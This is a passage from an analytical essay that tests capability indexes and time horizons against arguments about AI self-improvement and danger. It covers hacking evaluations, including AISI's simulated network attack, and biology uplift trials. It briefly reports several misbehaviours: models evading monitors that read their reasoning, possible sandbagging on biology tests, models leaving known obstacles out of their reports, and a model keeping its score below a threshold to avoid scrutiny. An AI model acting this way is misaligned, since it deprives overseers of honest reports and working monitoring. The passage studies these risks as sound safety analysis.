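Their paper offers a second way to estimate the missing number. An extra ECI point seems to be worth roughly as much as running 15–30% more copies of a model. Under their assumptions, the effect on research effort is this percentage times the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. The effect would reach 15% only if that share were between half and all of the budget. AI companies do not publish the share, but it is probably much lower than the shares for staff and experiments. Both methods therefore put the loop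 below the threshold, although they rely on the same 6.5 and the same estimated return to research.

### Measuring how much research AI does

The companies that build the models supply most of the figures on this. Cunningham and colleagues collect the following ones.

| Measure | Who measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up according to technical workers | METR, by survey | 1.4 to 2 times |
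| Speed-up according to Anthropic's staff | Anthropic, by survey | About 4 times |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | Anthropic | About 8 times as many in mid-2026 as in 2024 |
| How often the model beat human researchers at research decisions | Anthropic | 64% for Claude Mythos Preview, 50% for models from 2025 |
| Share of research computing power used to run coding models | OpenAI | Up 100-fold in six months |

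These figures all show increases, but none of them measures what the loop requires. Lines of code exaggerate the gain, as they did in Demirer and colleagues' study of GitHub. OpenAI's figure measures spending rather than results. Because a share can't exceed 100%, the figure also implies that the share was at most 1% six months earlier. Anthropic's comparison of research decisions comes closest to testing whether AI can make the judgements that research requires, but choosing well between options is only one step in building a better model.

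On benchmarks of AI research, models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but often fail at complex debugging. The most useful evidence would come from a randomised trial that gave researchers models of different strengths and measured how much more research they completed. METR similarly thinks that converting a time horizon into a research speed-up would require records of how long people spend prompting a model, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves.

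### Looking for a bend in the ECI

If AI were strongly speeding up its own development, the ECI should start to rise faster. Anthropic uses an ECI trend to check for this. Its system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, have included an internal version of the index since Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, says this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few scores link these benchmarks to the public ones, so the internal scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

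The test fits one straight line to the earlier part of the trend and another to the later part, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 would mean that capability, measured in ECI points, is now growing twice as fast as before. Anthropic's leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 gained about 13.6 points a year on the internal index. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, which came later, was only 1.0 point above it, which is within the trend's error.

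The size of this speed-up depends on when the second line begins. The slope ratio is about 1.4 if the extra 5.8 points built up over a year, and 2.7 if they built up over three months. Opus 4.7 can't affect the ratio, because the test uses only models that were Anthropic's best at release, and Mythos Preview was already stronger.

On the public index, however, Mythos Preview may be on the existing trend, according to outside estimates cited in Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Todd concludes that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress much. The internal index has more benchmarks and may pick up gains that the public one misses, but outsiders cannot recalculate it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines a risk report Anthropic published in February 2026, lists some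 results of Anthropic's internal monitoring for acceleration among the evidence METR saw, but that evidence is not public.

Even a clear acceleration in the scores would not show what caused it. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, while models that do not reason at length before answering have gained only 6. One new technique can therefore more than double the rate of gain without AI systems doing any of the research.

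Ordinary inputs also seem to be enough to explain the current pace. Training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and efficiency grows threefold, for a combined increase of 12- to 15-fold. At 6.5 ECI points per factor of e, that predicts a gain of 16 to 18 points a year, slightly more than the best models have achieved. This check is rough, because companies have published little about training compute since 2024 and the threefold figure may already include some help from AI. But the ECI trend so far shows no sign of a large extra source of progress.

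### Turning horizons into a date

The best-known forecasts of AI that automates its own development start from the time horizon. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) extended METR's trend to a "superhuman coder", which could do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The group behind it, the AI Futures Project, now forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

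In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now put the time horizon's doubling time at 4 months instead of 5.5. He changed that estimate partly because METR had switched to a new task suite. The group's next update moved the dates slightly earlier again.

The forecast also needs an assumption about whether future doublings will be easier or harder than past ones. One argument that they must get easier is that an AI able to do everything a person can would succeed at tasks of any length. Its horizon would then be infinite, which steady doubling never reaches. The AI Futures model represents the change in difficulty with a parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor. METR reports that changing this parameter alone can move the predicted arrival of the automated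 coder from 2028 to 2050.

As a simplified example, suppose the horizon is 12 hours and the next doubling takes four months. The factor is the length of each later doubling divided by the length of the one before. Ten doublings raise the horizon to about 12,300 hours, or six years of full-time work.

| Factor | Time for 3 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.8 months | 26 months |
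| 1.0 | 12 months | 40 months |
| 1.1 | 13.2 months | 64 months |

With a factor of 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months, whereas steady doubling gives a horizon of only six years by then. After the first year, the two forecasts differ by only about a third, far less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, so the data are not yet enough to distinguish them. The real model uses effective compute (training compute times algorithmic efficiency) instead of months, so a slowdown in spending on chips would delay the date further.

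The forecast therefore depends more on a judgement about the factor than on measured horizons. It also depends on a judgement about how long the horizon must be before human engineers are unnecessary, which METR's suite of solo tasks cannot settle.

An automated coder would not necessarily start Good's intelligence explosion either. Cunningham and colleagues point out that automating research is not enough if ideas get harder to find or something else holds research back. One possible constraint is computing power for experiments, which took up about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Forecasts for the two events also differ. Jack Clark of Anthropic gives a 60% chance that an AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029.

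### From *G* to *H*

An explosion in *G* matters to the wider world only if it also raises *H*. Cunningham and colleagues make the same distinction between narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, and broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms does not include broad capabilities, so AI could improve its algorithms ever faster while its usefulness elsewhere grew at an ordinary pace, perhaps because broader skills need data that is hard to collect. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, in fields where a program can check the work, such as software and mathematics.

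Any speedup from AI improving itself might be brief. Suppose two processes each use half the computing power in training, and AI can improve only the second. Even if the second process came to need no computing power, training would be only twice as efficient, and progress would then stall until AI could improve the first process too.

Chalmers's partial answer is that *G* can lead to *H* indirectly, by bringing the ability to build systems with *H*. For example, a system that is good only at improving algorithms might find a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help them in fields with little data. How often this happens is an empirical question, and the ECI is poorly suited to studying it because it combines narrow and broad skills in one number and probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. A narrow acceleration could therefore look like a general one.

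## Using the measures in the claim that capable AI is dangerous

An AI that keeps raising its own score threatens people only if a high score comes with the ability to do harm. The danger premise asserts this link, which is easier to examine once the whole argument uses one measured quantity. With the ECI in place of "intelligence", the argument becomes:

1. Growth: AI systems will reach an ECI of at least 180.
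2. Danger: a system with an ECI of at least 180 could escape human control or cause a catastrophe.
3. Orthogonality: a system with any ECI may have more or less any final goal.
4. Conclusion: there will be AI systems that could escape human control or cause a catastrophe, and their goals may lead them to do so.

The figure of 180 is an example, and any number works if it is the same in the growth and danger premises. "ECI" refers to the same calculation in every line, so the argument no longer makes the switch between two senses of a word that Müller and Cannon criticize.

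The growth premise is now easy to check. GPT-6 Astra had an ECI of 166 in September 2026, and at the recent rate of 14 points a year the best model would reach 180 about a year later. The danger premise has no comparable support. No model has scored 180, and the benchmarks in the index do not involve escaping from anybody. Defending the premise means showing two things:

- Prediction: ECI scores track dangerous skills, such as hacking, closely enough that a score of 180 implies a certain level of skill.
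- Sufficiency: that level of skill is enough to get past the people and defences in the way.

Chalmers's version of the growth argument has a similar gap, between the ability that amplifies itself and the abilities people care about.

### Hacking skill

Hacking is one of the best-measured dangerous abilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has adapted METR's time-horizon method to measure it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a suite of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. AISI focuses on the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

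AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words that the model processes) to keep results from different years comparable. Results under this limit understate what models can do, but without it the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above the trend. It is hard to tell how far above, because only six of the tasks take a person eight hours or more and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time.

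A separate study by the research firm Lyptus, also using METR's method, found that time horizons on offensive cyber tasks have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. It put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about three hours, a quarter of the 12 hours METR found for software tasks. Lyptus capped each attempt at two million tokens and used completion times from different experts, which may explain part of the gap.

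Meanwhile, the general ECI stayed on its steady trend. Epoch AI used its cybersecurity index to see whether hacking skill had jumped. Its other domain indexes keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit and re-estimate only the models' capabilities, using scores from one domain. The general index contains almost no security tests, so Epoch AI first added 34 and refitted everything for the cybersecurity index (Epoch AI, *Domain-specific ECI*).

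Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the released version of Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the cyber trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). At 14 ECI points a year, seven months is about eight points. Outside estimates put Mythos Preview roughly on the general trend, so someone watching only the general score would probably have missed the jump in cyber capability.

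The cyber index has its own limits:

- **Trends.** Epoch AI scales every domain index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. The cyber index can therefore reveal a sudden jump, but not whether hacking skill has grown faster than general ability over several years.
- **Overlap.** It includes AISI's security challenges and simulated attacks, so it does not independently confirm AISI's findings.
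- **Weights.** The tests that Epoch AI lists add up to 34 if each of OpenAI's 15 simulated networks counts separately. Nearly half of the entries would then be one developer's tests of its own models.

Even hacking takes more than one skill, since an attacker has to find a weakness and then build an exploit that uses it. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance at building exploits but is less sure that it was one at finding weaknesses. Serious vulnerabilities reported at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, soon after Anthropic gave the model to companies to secure their software. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits to the project, and earlier models might have found many of the same faults with that much spending. In curl, which had been heavily audited and already checked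 with AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

### A simulated attack

The short security puzzles used to measure a time horizon are still very different from an attack on a defended organisation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a test that is closer to such an attack. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI gave the models only an objective, which was to gain control of the Windows systems in the company's research division. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the limit in AISI's horizon tests, and cost $168.

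According to Lee, GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the general ECI, only four points more than GPT-5.6 Sol. That gap is about three and a half months of progress at the recent rate. Uncertainty about a single model's score can be almost as large as the gap. For example, o3's 90% interval is about three points wide.

For the ECI formula to produce such a sudden change, Zero Energy would need a much steeper curve than ARC-AGI, where a rise from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points. A single task could have such a curve, so a four-point difference may be enough. Alternatively, GPT-6 Astra may be better at hacking than its general score suggests, as Mythos Preview seems to be. In either case, the scores of 162 and 166 gave little reason to expect that one model would always fail and the other always succeed.

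The result is weaker evidence about sufficiency. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and that nobody was monitoring the network or responding to attacks. AISI also had to turn off one set of Windows protections because they worked badly with the simulation, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. But AISI expects that larger budgets, better scaffolding or a human partner could improve the results. Peter Haigh, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

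To escape human control, an AI would also have to get past the people watching it. OpenAI tests part of this ability by checking whether a model can evade monitors that read its written reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra was better at this than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, according to OpenAI's assessment, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. These tests come closer to measuring what the danger premise describes than any score in the ECI does. But evading a monitor in some tests is a small part of escaping, which would also require the model to keep running and obtain resources once people noticed.

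### Biology questions and laboratory work

In biology, high scores on test questions have been a poor guide to what people can do with a model's help. Experts scored 48% on AISI's chemistry questions and 38% on its biology questions. AI models have since far surpassed the experts in biology and are quickly catching up in chemistry. AISI says knowledge alone is far from sufficient to match the laboratory support a PhD researcher can give.

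In a randomised trial of practical laboratory work, 153 novices attempted a core sequence of tasks, some with the help of AI models from mid-2025 and others with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

Those percentages match 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. A rough 95% interval from these counts puts the AI group's chance of finishing between about a fifth of the other group's and nearly three times it. The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it cannot rule out that they doubled the success rate. Reliably detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take about 430 people in each group.

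Completing a whole sequence is also a demanding standard. If a sequence has five steps and novices get each one right 55% of the time, about 5% of them would finish. If AI raised the rate to 60% per step, about 8% would finish, and a trial of this size would probably miss the difference. AI may therefore help with single steps even if few people finish the whole sequence. This may be why the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* can state that AI systems help non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would once have been out of their reach.

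The question sets show what a model knows, and the trial shows what untrained people could do with the models of mid-2025. Neither shows what experts could do with a model, or what untrained people could do with a current one. The best ECI score has risen by about 16 points since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and one trial is not enough to work out how much difference those points make. Repeating the trial with models of different ECI scores would help. If completion rates rose steadily with the score, that would be some evidence that the ECI predicts this kind of danger.

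### Scores and goals

The orthogonality thesis is about a system's goals, which neither measure records. Two models with opposite final goals would get the same ECI and time horizon if they were equally able and tried equally hard.

However, a model whose goals gave it a reason to look weak could fail tests on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising that it was being tested, and its results on some biology tests slipped slightly. thezvi worries that sandbagging may be the cause, but this is unconfirmed. Sandbagging would make a score depend on a model's goals as well as its ability. The orthogonality thesis allows for exceptions, because it covers only "more or less" any combination of intelligence and goals. Müller and Cannon take this qualification to exclude paradoxes such as a goal that requires the agent to become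 less intelligent.

The thesis claims only that a capable system *could* have bad goals, so it leaves open whether more capable models tend to behave better in practice. If they do, the risk is smaller even if the thesis is true. In 2024 Ren and colleagues compared a general capability score with results on safety benchmarks for dozens of language models. Stronger models did better on many of the safety benchmarks, including tests of ethical judgement and truthfulness. They did worse on tests of hazardous knowledge, where knowing more counts as less safe. Ren and colleagues warned that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

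A test of ethical judgement mostly measures whether a model knows what people consider right, so the ethics scores don't show that more intelligent models have better goals. Häggström's Go program could accept that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments, do it anyway, and still get full marks on a benchmark about the commandments.

More recent results give little sign that models behave better as they become more capable. OpenAI considers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol its most capable released models for security work. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also found that they had become easier to trick into answering dangerous requests, and adjusted them before release. This is weak evidence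 because it compares models from one company over one generation, but it fits the view that capability and good behaviour can vary separately.

### Is the worry about reflection answered?

Using a single score avoids the equivocation that Müller and Cannon allege. It doesn't address their worry that a system able to consider everything relevant would also consider whether its goals were worth pursuing, because an ECI of 180 doesn't prevent a system from doing this. In the restated argument, their worry is a reason to doubt that the orthogonality thesis holds at high scores.

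Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference between instrumental and general intelligence with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general must keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. But the example of the general is weaker than it looks, because the goal is still to win the war and only the plan changes.

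The models that solved Zero Energy similarly formed hypotheses, ran experiments, built their own tools and found routes that AISI had not planned, while still pursuing the objective AISI had set. This is some evidence that a system can consider a much wider range of means without questioning the goal. The evidence is weak because carrying out an assigned task in a test is different from having a final goal, and AISI had disabled the safeguards that might have made the models refuse.

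Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with a helpful way to frame the question. As a system reflects, its goal may change until the system settles on one. If the orthogonality thesis is right, it could settle on almost any goal. If there are moral truths that every sufficiently intelligent agent discovers and obeys, it always settles on the same goal. There may also be a limited number of goals it can settle on, in which case designers would have to start the system off close to a good one.

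Deciding between these possibilities would require evidence about how the goals of AI systems change as they become more capable. Benchmark scores and time horizons don't provide this evidence, so replacing "intelligence" with a score leaves the worry unanswered.

### Using a score as an alarm

The best case for the measures is that reaching a threshold score can prompt people to examine a model more closely. This use does not assume that models become dangerous at any particular score, and it requires much less of the measures than a claim about an intelligence explosion does. The units need not be equal, because all that matters is whether a model is above or below the threshold, and nobody has to place humans on the scale. METR's figure of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview is vague, but it is enough to apply a rule that begins at eight hours.

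The European Union's AI Act already uses a cruder proxy, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A capability score at least reflects what a model can do, as well as how much computing power went into it.

A threshold fails if many dangerous models fall below it, so it has to be low enough to include models that are unusually good at something dangerous. Suppose that dangerous hacking skill typically arrives at an ECI of 170. A model seven months ahead of the trend in hacking, as Mythos Preview was, would have that skill at about 162. If the lead were 13 months, the upper end of Epoch AI's interval, the model would have the skill at about 155. Requiring full security tests above 155 would catch such a model, but it would also mean testing ordinary models about a year before they became dangerous. That seems reasonable, since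 an unnecessary test does far less harm than a missed danger.

Some models would still get past the rule. A model trained mainly for hacking might score low on the general index. The early version of Mythos Preview has a cyber ECI but no general one, so the rule could not have applied to it. Versions of the same model can also differ in capability. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview completed, in 3 of 10 attempts, a simulated attack that no model had completed before. A legal threshold would also give developers a reason to keep a model's score just below it, and might give the same reason to a model that wanted to avoid scrutiny.

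Developers set thresholds by domain. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how AI companies specify when a model's cyber capabilities call for more assessment or stronger safeguards, and acknowledges that these thresholds can be difficult to set and evaluate. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry, but only GPT-6.2 Astra reached "High" for AI self-improvement.

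A single score could reproduce this pattern if it had a separate cut-off for each domain and GPT-6.2 Sol fell just short of the one for self-improvement. But finding the cut-offs would take the same tests of hacking, biology and AI research that companies already use to set thresholds by domain. The general score could then save effort by showing which models can safely skip those tests.
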